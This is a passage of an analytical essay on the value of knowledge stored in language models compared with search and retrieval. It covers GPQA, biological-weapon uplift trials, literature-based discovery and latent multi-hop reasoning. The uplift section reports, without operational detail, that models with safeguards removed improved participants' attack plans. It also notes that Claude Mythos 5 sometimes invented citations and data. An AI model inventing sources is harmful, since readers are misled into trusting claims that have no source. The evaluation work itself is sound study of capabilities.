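Larger models also learn from fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that large enough models can memorise a random sequence after seeing it once. This should help with rare facts, since a fact mentioned on only three web pages can't appear 1,000 times in training unless those pages are repeated.

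Leading models have already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so more capacity won't add much knowledge of that kind. Better recall would add more. Scaling will mostly fill in obscure details within fields that models already cover. For example, a model that knows the main cases in contract law will learn the minor ones. Such knowledge is part of what separates an expert from a good student.

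### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thinks models should store much less. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training does two unrelated things: it fills a network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the network solve problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on what they have memorised, which may be why agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. He says people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns.

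He also thinks that models are large mainly because their training text is so bad. A random document from a pre-training set is likely to be "total garbage", such as stock tickers, and a network needs a lot of weights to compress it all. With cleaner data, developers could build what he calls a cognitive core, a model that keeps the ability to solve problems but drops most of the facts. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough. The model would detect when a question needed a fact it hadn't stored, and look it up.

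Some evidence supports him. Li's results imply that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters while facts cannot, as one would expect if the two were separable. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that did well on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion distinct tokens, very few by current standards, although it also kept some general knowledge. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model trained from the start to copy facts from an external database instead of memorising them. People can then correct or delete a fact by editing the database, whereas changing a fact stored in a model's weights is very hard.

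*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) attaches a bank of 4.6 billion memory parameters to a core model of 160 million. Each training document updates the core and only a small, relevant part of the bank, so unrelated text doesn't keep overwriting the weights that store rare facts. Training the whole system takes less than 1.7 times the computing power needed for the core alone. The facts are still stored in trained parameters, so the method supports separating knowledge from reasoning but not getting rid of the knowledge.

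Karpathy concedes that a model needs some knowledge, because if it has to look everything up, "you can't think in your head". Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with him about how much. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz doubts that knowledge hinders a model at all. He argues that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", and points to young people as an example. Calderon and colleagues add that a model can use stored knowledge quickly and combine it across contexts.

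The case of the missed tumour suggests another difficulty. A small core could look up the survival rate and the legal threshold for causation, but it first has to realise that the threshold matters. Karpathy would keep a "basic curriculum" of knowledge and leave out the esoteric parts. That works if the curriculum is enough for the model to know what to search for. It may not be enough when a question crosses two specialties, because knowledge that is basic to a lawyer can be esoteric to an oncologist.

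Retrieval makes up for some missing knowledge. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that on seven of nine benchmarks, retrieval helped most in models that were small or had little training for their size. But frontier developers have not moved towards tiny cores. Although Karpathy remarked in 2025 that the leading models had become smaller, the huge Kimi K3 has since appeared. Li estimates from GPT-5.5's factual recall that it is equivalent to a downloadable model with about 4.7 trillion parameters (plausible range 1.5 to 15 trillion).

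## What does knowledge inside the model add to a search engine?

Anyone with a phone can search much of what people have published. A sceptic could therefore argue that a model that has memorised a textbook has little advantage over a person who can open it, and that breadth of knowledge saves only a few minutes per question. Models' huge lead over individuals on knowledge exams would then mean little, since hardly anyone has to answer from memory at work.

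GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) tests this objection fairly directly. David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 multiple-choice questions that outsiders would struggle to answer even with the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, after spending an average of more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting errors they spotted in retrospect.

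The outsiders' score of 34 per cent is even worse than it looks, because guessing among four options earns 25 per cent. If they worked out a share *x* of the answers and guessed the rest, their score was *x* + (1 − *x*)/4, so *x* was 0.12, or about one question in eight. By the same calculation, the specialists worked out 53 to 65 per cent of the answers.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent, according to Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Developers usually run this test themselves, but Epoch AI found that most of the scores they reported for models from 2023 to 2025 agreed closely with its own. (Human scores on the Diamond questions would not be a fair comparison. A question qualified only if both specialists who checked it were right and most of the outsiders were wrong.)

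The outsiders in GPQA were intelligent people with the whole web and plenty of time, but they still failed on questions that most specialists could answer, so being able to look things up is evidently not the same as knowing them. The questions were written to defeat search engines, though, and a search engine works fine for a fact like the boiling point of ethanol. Better reasoning probably explains much of the rise in models' scores, and models may have trained on some of the questions, which have been public for years.

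### What a searcher has to know already

Two inspectors, Ana and Ben, independently check an old steel bridge for cracks. Ana finds 30 and Ben finds 24, and 20 of the cracks are on both lists. How many did they both miss?

An engineer with a search engine will probably start by looking up how many cracks inspectors usually miss. She will find inspection manuals and studies of other bridges, which are relevant but contain no method for using two overlapping lists. The method she needs is in books about counting fish. Biologists net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch and see what share of it is marked. The cracks on Ana's list are like the marked fish, and Ben's list is like the second batch. Ana found 20 of Ben's 24 cracks, or five in six. If she found the same share of all the cracks, her 30 are five-sixths of the total, which must be 36. The two lists together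 contain 34 different cracks, so the inspectors missed about two.

A model that knows some ecology as well as engineering may recognise that counting cracks is like counting fish, and tell the engineer that biologists call the method mark and recapture. With that name she can find the formula in seconds, instead of guessing the vocabulary of a subject she has never studied. She might find it without the name, since modern search engines match meanings as well as exact words, and some software engineers use the same method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. The bigger problem is that she has no reason to think such a method exists, so she may well just use an average from a manual.

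Suppose she does find a page on mark and recapture. It will list several assumptions, and she has to work out which matter for a bridge. One is that no fish enter or leave the lake between the two catches, which is no problem if both inspections took place on the same day. Another is that every fish is equally easy to catch, which fails badly for cracks, because both inspectors will see a long crack in the open and both may miss a hairline crack under paint. Their lists therefore overlap more than they should, and the estimate of two missed cracks is too low. The page won't mention paint, so she has to work out for herself how the assumption about fish applies to cracks.

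She could improve the estimate by grouping the cracks by length and calculating each group separately. Then she would need to know how fast cracks of each length grow, and whether a few more hairline cracks would weaken the bridge before the next inspection. Each answer affects what she should ask next. A model with the relevant facts in its weights can use them at any step without first deciding to look something up. An agent could search before every step instead, but a search only helps if the agent can identify roughly what information it might be missing.

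Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* discusses one of the hardest problems in the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, a game in which one player places cities and the other's choices determine which cities have roads between them. The winning strategy makes the roads form a Gabriel graph, in which two points are joined only if the circle with those points at opposite ends contains no other point. The problem doesn't mention Gabriel graphs and probably none of the contestants had heard of them, so a contestant with a search engine would have had little to type in. Several language models still recognised that Gabriel graphs were relevant. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy got further with the idea than earlier models had, but its proof contained a step that works only if the number of cities is finite.

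### When looking it up works better

The usual way to combine a model with a collection of documents is retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues named in 2020. In a typical system, software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into a similar list, picks the passages whose lists are closest to it, and adds those passages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer using both the passages and its own knowledge. An agent can also write its own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again.

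For the bridge, retrieval works better than the model's own knowledge whenever the engineer needs a fact that the model didn't learn in training. The last inspection report is in the county's files. The authorities may have revised the repair standard after training ended. And the model may never have stored a fact as rare as the properties of a steel that one mill made for a few years in the 1920s.

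Retrieval also lets people check the answer. If the model cites the repair standard, the engineer can open it and read the clause, but nobody can trace a claim to its source by looking at the model's weights. For a safety decision, being able to check the source may matter more than the accuracy of the model's first answer.

Search improves scores even on questions whose answers are hard to look up. It helped OpenAI's deep research agent take an early lead on Humanity's Last Exam, although some of that lead came from a stronger underlying model. In September 2026, Vellum listed scores on the exam with tools of 65.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both models therefore failed more than a third of the questions, despite their broad knowledge and access to search. Some of these failures must be errors in reasoning, and others may involve facts that are on the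 web but that the model never searches for.

A model with a search tool can still cite sources that don't exist. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published results from biology and chemistry tests of its model Claude Mythos 5, most of which gave the model web search. Reviewers found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, but it still sometimes invented citations and data. Anthropic expects that better software around the model would fix much of this problem, but until then readers need to open the sources to catch invented ones.

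The two methods also depend on each other. A model that knows less needs retrieval more, but it also writes worse queries and judges the results less well. The engineer gets the most from a model that knows about mark and recapture without looking it up, but looks up the repair standard even if it thinks it remembers it.

### Searching the mathematical literature

Mathematics is a good example of how a model's knowledge can complement a search engine, because a useful theorem may be in a paper from another branch, under a name the searcher doesn't know. For its evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch AI hired two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to try the model in their own areas. Both had already used other models extensively for mathematics. xAI paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept control of what it published.

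They were most impressed by its literature searches. Naskręcki thought it might become his first choice for finding papers in a field, and said it found connections between fields that he might otherwise have missed. He gave it the very elaborate task of working out the structure of certain curves, and it included far more relevant literature than Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini-high did. It also wrote small programs to test ideas as it searched. Panova found that it sometimes turned up obscure but correct references. On a problem from her own research, it retrieved formulas that she said "even experts might not know about", but it got the final calculation wrong.

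Panova also tried what she called camouflaged problems, whose wording hides their area of mathematics. Grok 4 searched in every direction and reached many dead ends. Naskręcki similarly found that on very hard problems the model started many searches with no apparent strategy. This fits the story of the bridge. The model's searches found material that few specialists knew when it recognised the subject, but more searching gave it more ways to go wrong when it didn't.

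Two mathematicians' impressions are limited evidence, and neither timed the model against a colleague with an ordinary search engine. Grok 4 is also old by now. It solved one of the 48 hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, on which OpenAI reports a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so Panova's complaint about the calculation probably would not apply to a current model. It is harder to know whether current models' searches still wander, since a test of hard but clearly labelled problems might not reveal it.

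### Trials against the internet

Several trials have measured what a model adds for people who already have the internet. Many concern biological weapons, because developers want to know whether their models would help an attacker more than a search engine does. The participants only write plans, which experts then grade.

The earliest results did not show a large effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial for the research organisation RAND, in which some teams planned a biological attack using only the internet and others also had one of two language models. Each of the 36 participants could spend up to 80 hours on the task over at most seven weeks. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that the plans written with models scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a difference that chance could easily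 explain (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Some participants complained that their model refused to answer or gave vague replies, so safeguards may have kept them from using some of the model's knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison had only about 25 people per side, so only a very large effect would have been. GPT-4 didn't make people faster. The experts may have gained more than the students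 because OpenAI gave the experts a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

By 2025 the gains were much larger. Anthropic removed the safeguards from its models and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (each plus or minus 11 to 13 points). All participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical mistakes.

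Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this trial with an earlier one that found no effect, and notes that models improved substantially in between. It also argues that the web is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. These explanations seem right but incomplete. Removing the safeguards probably contributed too, and the way graders score documents may have as well. OpenAI noticed that people who used GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, while people who found a detail by searching did not always write it down.

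It is also unclear how much of the 2025 gain came from knowledge in the model's weights. Anthropic's participants could use Claude's own research tools, so part of the gain may have come from Claude searching better than they did. OpenAI's trial avoids this problem because its GPT-4 could not browse the web, and the measured gain was small. But GPT-4 was much weaker than current models, so that result doesn't show how much they would add without search. A trial that gave one group a current model with search and another group the same model without it would help settle the question.

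Later trials suggest that the person may now contribute less than the model. Scale AI gave biology problems to people with no expertise in biology, some from scientific backgrounds and some from the humanities. Those who had several leading models consistently did better than those who had only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several of the tests. The models alone often did even better.

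Anthropic found something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. PhD biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write a specialised protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who had the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six with only the internet, but no participant in any group wrote a complete protocol. In another five runs, the model worked as an agent without a biologist and averaged 4.0 failures. The samples are tiny, but they provide no evidence that a biologist's involvement improved the result.

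In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026, six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

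Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. It may have, but if the six teams had been equally good, teams without specialists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been with only a search engine. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, which is weaker evidence than a control group would have provided.

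Good written plans may also be of limited use in practice. In a 2025 laboratory trial, models did not significantly improve novices' overall success. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models had often given the novices incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic praised its ability to pull together weeks' worth of reading from different disciplines in a single session. Several independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression may be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The engineer on the bridge has this problem if a model suggests a method used for fish, since she can check the arithmetic but may not realise that the method assumes all the cracks are equally easy to see. The experts also found that the model could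 not consistently produce ideas that went beyond the published literature.

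## Why might knowing many fields fail to produce discoveries?

The scientific literature can imply things that nobody has noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His first example was Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up too readily in the cold. A few reports had mentioned that patients' blood was thicker than normal and their red cells stiffer. Researchers studying diet had found that fish oil thins the blood and makes red cells more flexible. Anyone who read both would at least wonder whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's, but nobody had suggested it in print.

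Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil affects the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. No citations connected the two groups. In this pattern, one literature links A (fish oil) to B (thinner blood), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and nobody has linked A to C.

Such a chain proves nothing without a trial. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be a side effect of the disease and not a cause. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had given fish oil to Raynaud's patients in a controlled trial and concluded that it may improve their tolerance to cold. The trial had only 32 patients, so it is weak evidence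 for the treatment, but it is good evidence that reading across fields can produce a hypothesis worth testing.

Ten years after the first case, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) listed seven cases in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. They had found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, pointed out that besides missing links, the literature can hide a refutation or qualification of an accepted hypothesis. For example, in one of the seven cases, doctors already had evidence that the painkiller indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found indirect evidence that it might also make patients' thinking worse.

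### Half a million pairs

If science has 1,000 specialties, they make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A person who has mastered three specialties covers three pairs. Covering every pair once would take at least 166,500 such people, and in practice far more, because people tend to combine neighbouring subjects. Probably very few people are experts on both blood flow and soil mechanics, for example. The problem gets worse as science grows, since doubling the number of specialties roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

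A language model that knows all 1,000 specialties has the knowledge from both sides of every pair in its weights. Most of the roughly 500,000 pairs presumably contain nothing of interest, but if even one in a thousand contains a connection like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's, there would be about 500 discoveries to make.

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked why models, which he said had memorised more or less all of human knowledge, had never made a discovery by connecting two known facts. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice when two facts about symptoms pointed to a cure. By February 2025 he had still heard no good answer, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). *Dwarkesh's Question* also recalls its author's 2023 joke that models probably had made such connections and "we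 just haven't asked them", but is less sure of this two years later.

The person in Patel's comparison is hypothetical, so it is hard to know what she would notice. Swanson deliberately searched a database of millions of medical records for these links, and he and Smalheiser published seven in a decade. Still, language models had produced none, even though many millions of people were using them by 2023.

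### Not clever enough, or too obedient?

Amodei replied mainly that the models weren't skilled enough yet. They showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of a particular novelist, and drew the connections an ordinary person would. He admitted he had no real answer to why their huge advantage in knowledge hadn't already made up for their lack of skill. His best guess was that a discovery takes both the connection and a fairly high level of skill. He expected knowledge to help most in biology, which is so complicated that you need to know a lot, whereas in physics you need to think and come up with a formula. He said the models were "just on the cusp" of being able to put what they knew together.

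If models already had the necessary knowledge in 2023 and lacked only reasoning skill, they should make discoveries once their reasoning improves, even if they learn few new facts.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that developers are building models that resemble the student he once was. He had been a top student all his life, but when he started a PhD he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict what an examiner would ask, but struggled to invent anything that wasn't in a book or to doubt what he had learned. Wolf says models do "manifold filling", meaning that if you picture human knowledge as points on a surface, they fill in the gaps between the points. Copernicus instead rejected the view, held by nearly every writer of his day, that the sun went round the earth. Fortune (2025) reports Wolf's related argument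 that a model is built to produce the most likely answer, while great discoveries and works of art are usually the most interesting one.

Wolf may be right about Copernicus, but his argument doesn't explain why models haven't made discoveries like Swanson's. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's is a clear case of filling a gap, because nobody had to doubt a textbook or ask a strange question to find it. If models are good at filling gaps, they should have found many such links, but Wolf himself says that they hadn't connected previously unrelated facts.

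His own example of CRISPR also suggests that a discovery may have to wait for new experiments. He says that biologists knew it as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes, but they had known this for only five. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and showed that they were part of an immune system in 2007. Doudna and Charpentier made their proposal in 2012, after their own experiments had revealed how one of the system's proteins finds and cuts DNA. Even someone who had memorised and boldly questioned the whole literature of 2007 would have lacked that fact.

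### Nobody asked

The essayist Gwern Branwen offers one explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model runs only when someone gives it a prompt, and then it works on that prompt, whereas people keep thinking when they have no task. They may think of a clever reply hours too late, or remember something a girl did at a party decades ago and suddenly realise that she was flirting. Gwern suspects that the brain constantly compares memories in the background and brings a pair to consciousness only when it is interesting.

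(He also mentions a simpler possibility, which he thinks might be enough on its own. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so it can't build on its own thoughts from one day to the next. He knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who has ever produced a major new idea.)

He proposes giving models a similar process, a "day-dreaming loop". Software picks two items at random from a large store of facts and gives them to a model, which looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as the same problem appearing in different fields or one item contradicting the other. A model acting as a critic then scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the scores are high enough, the idea goes into the store, where later rounds can combine it with something else. The loop could therefore reach ideas that need three or four facts, although it compares only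 two items at a time.

The loop relies on judging being easier than inventing, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. It would still be expensive, since almost every pair is worthless. Gwern guesses from the human case that background thinking would cost at most 20 times as much as ordinary use, but he also says a good system might cost 100 times as much per task. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects AI developers to pay instead and train cheaper models on the results.

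An invented example suggests that the main problem might be the critic's errors rather than the cost of checking. A store of a million facts makes about 500 billion pairs. At a tenth of a cent per pair, checking them all would cost $500 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. Suppose that one pair in a billion contains a real discovery, and that the critic recognises every one of them but also wrongly approves one worthless pair in 10,000, an error rate most human experts would be delighted to have. The loop would then deliver 500 discoveries among 50 million worthless pairs. A scientist who tested them one by one would expect to go through 100,000 for each success.

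Attempts to automate Swanson's method met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's disease and ranked everything that shared intermediate links with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A later study, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used only records from before 1986 and filtered out unpromising links. With the better of its two ranking rules, this moved fish oil from 128th to 45th, which is a big improvement, but a doctor working down the list would still have had 44 other ideas to consider first. (Some of those may have been good ideas too. Nobody has tested them all.)

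Swanson and Smalheiser avoided this by having an expert judge what their program, ARROWSMITH, found. The program listed the words that appeared in article titles on both subjects, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones, and the expert decided which of the shared words were meaningful. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this step required a high level of subject expertise. Older text-mining programs could not supply that expertise, but a model that knows both subjects might now be able to.

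### Joining two facts inside the network

Gwern's proposal assumes that models don't already connect their knowledge during training. Researchers have tested this with questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A model that reasons in writing can first name Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. In latent two-hop reasoning, the model answers without writing out this intermediate step, called the bridge.

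The design of a transformer makes this difficult because information passes through the layers once, in order. If the network stores the singer of the song in a late layer and the singer's mother in an early one, it finds Stevie Wonder only after passing the layer where it could look up his mother. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the network then starts again from the first layer with the name in its input.

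Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of both steps inside models. They found strong evidence that models identify the bridge, and larger models did this better. The evidence that models then use the bridge to find the answer was only moderate, and did not improve with size. Results varied a lot by type of question, and for some types models seemed to take both steps on more than 80 per cent of prompts.

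A model can also answer such a question correctly without combining facts, if some web page states the full answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. They trained models, including GPT-4o, on statements that, for example, Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact perfectly and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

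Models did better if both facts had appeared in the same training document. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For instance, after learning that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, a model might correctly name Scala's creator when asked who created her favourite language. A small version of Llama 3 got about 20 per cent of such questions right, although it knew the real fact about 65 per cent of the time.

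Models most easily connect facts that people have already written about together. This is a disadvantage for discovery, where links such as Swanson's are valuable because nobody has yet written about the facts together.

Later work suggests that part of the failure came from how the facts were taught. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught models new facts, for example that a woman had become a citizen of Japan. The models often still named the head of state of her old country when asked for her country's head of state. Shi found that fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) mostly affects the network's final output, but the lookup for the head of state uses the country represented in the middle layers, which was still the old one. When Shi put the network's normal representation of Japan into those layers, the lookup largely worked again.

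Shi then trained models to store new facts in that form. One 7-billion-parameter model's score on the two-step questions rose from 30 to 71 per cent. The model often failed to join even facts from its original training, scoring only 54 per cent on equivalent questions about them. Shi's method may not explain Balesni and colleagues' results with two invented facts, because all of Shi's bridges were things the models already knew.

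Irrelevant information makes joining facts harder. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting statements as well as the two they need. A small transformer they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100 per cent accuracy. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that even when a network has correctly found the bridge, the item that links the two facts, its higher layers often don't use it.

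Most of these experiments used small or old models, and newer ones do much better. On questions such as which element's atomic number equals a certain composer's age at death, GPT-4 got about 10 per cent right when it had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 46 per cent, and 60 per cent when the prompt included meaningless filler that let it do more computation before answering.

Training can also sometimes join facts scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and one identified only by a code number. No document named the second city, yet the models could identify it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out their reasoning. This was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns. The task was also easier than Swanson's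 problem in one respect, because every document mentioned the same code number, which linked the facts.

A model can still find Swanson's link if someone asks the right question. It can write down what is unusual about the blood of Raynaud's patients, then list things that thin the blood, and fish oil will be among them. But learning 1,000 fields does not automatically compare all 499,500 pairs of them. Someone has to use more computing power to compare most pairs, which supports Gwern's explanation.

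### From an idea to a result

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is similar to Gwern's loop, except that a scientist gives it a goal. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Juraj Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes several agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, and agents combine and improve the winners.

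In one test, it searched for existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, which is close to the kind of discovery Patel had in mind. Some of its suggestions killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses a patient could plausibly take. That is encouraging, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people.

The best-known test was about how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, which José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for years. These pieces build their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. The team had worked out, but not yet published, that the pieces can pick up tails from many viruses, which lets them enter many species. The team put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later it ranked the same explanation first.

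New Scientist then reported that much of the answer had already been published. The team had given the system their own 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. When they wrote it, they believed that a piece of DNA could only take tails from a virus in the same cell, and the system may have succeeded partly because it overlooked that restriction. Penadés thought that everything had been published, but in separate bits that the system put together. New Scientist also quoted a critic who said that the drugs the system had suggested for liver scarring were already well known to work against it.

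If Penadés is right, the system did what Swanson did, and it doesn't matter that the pieces were already in print. But this case is weaker evidence about breadth, because the pieces all came from one narrow area of microbiology. It is also weaker because Swanson's achievement was to think of fish oil at all, whereas here the scientists had chosen the question and supplied the most important paper.

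Ideas are also easy to overrate before anyone has tried them. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to propose projects in their own field, the study of language models, and had a model propose others. Experts who rated the proposals without knowing the source judged the model's ideas more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas) and slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct, so generating more soon stopped helping.

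In a follow-up study in 2025, Si and his colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each, and other experts reviewed the finished work. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the human ideas finished ahead on several. The reviewers who scored the ideas before they were carried out had apparently rewarded the model for sounding original. The critic in Gwern's loop could make the same mistake, and nobody would be testing the ideas to correct it.

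### Since Patel asked

Patel's claim that models had made no discoveries is now out of date. AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics, including Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026, Amodei said models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, and had gone further in programming.

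This fits his 2023 explanation fairly well, since models already had wide knowledge then and made the discoveries once they could reason better. But the newer systems also use far more computing power on each problem and try many more approaches, so the discoveries may be partly due to search. They don't yet contradict Wolf's view. He predicted that AI would soon produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't count because someone else would have posed the problem.

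The rest of the puzzle is mostly about finding connections no one has asked about. In the mathematical cases and the co-scientist's tests, people chose the problem. A model that waits for a question will not bring up fish oil unless someone mentions Raynaud's. *Daydream // Residue* (2026), an anonymous hobby project, is one attempt to build Gwern's loop. It compares saved notes and articles without a prompt and keeps whatever passes an independent check, but most runs produce nothing.

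Mathematics probably came first because its results are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a system can generate a million bad ideas and discard them without anyone having to review them. Medicine has no such automatic check. Swanson waited two years for a trial with 32 patients, and a model that found 500 equally good links would need 500 trials.

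## What do AI's results in mathematics show about breadth?

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than *n*, and nearly everyone who worked on the problem believed him. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, using a branch of mathematics that few people who studied the problem knew well.

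OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem as one of a collection posed by Erdős. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) shortened the proof, and all nine of them, who come from different parts of mathematics, added their own comments on the result. This makes the disproof an unusually good case for asking how much the model's breadth of knowledge mattered.

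### Erdős's grid

Points in a straight row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more, about 2*n*, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours one unit away and each pair uses two points.

Erdős improved on this by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, 12 points lie exactly 5 units from any given point. Four are straight along the grid lines, and you reach the other eight by going 3 units one way and 4 the other. That gives about 6*n* pairs. At a distance of √65 there are 16 such points, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². At a distance of √1105 there are 32.

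The increase comes from prime factors. 65 is 5 × 13, and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of partners each point has. But multiplying by 17 also makes the distance √17 times longer, so the grid has to be √17 times wider and taller, which takes 17 times as many points. The next doubling takes 29 times as many, and the one after that takes 37 times as many.

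Each doubling takes more points than the last, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős's grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, and the part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that no arrangement gives more than about *n*^(4/3) pairs, which left a wide gap between the proven limit and the grid's total.

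### Keeping the price fixed

Suppose that each doubling of the number of partners per point required multiplying the number of points by the same factor, say 100. After *f* doublings, each point would have 2^*f* partners in a set of *n* = 100^*f* points, and the number of pairs would grow like *n*^1.15, which would easily refute the conjecture. The model found a way to keep this factor from rising.

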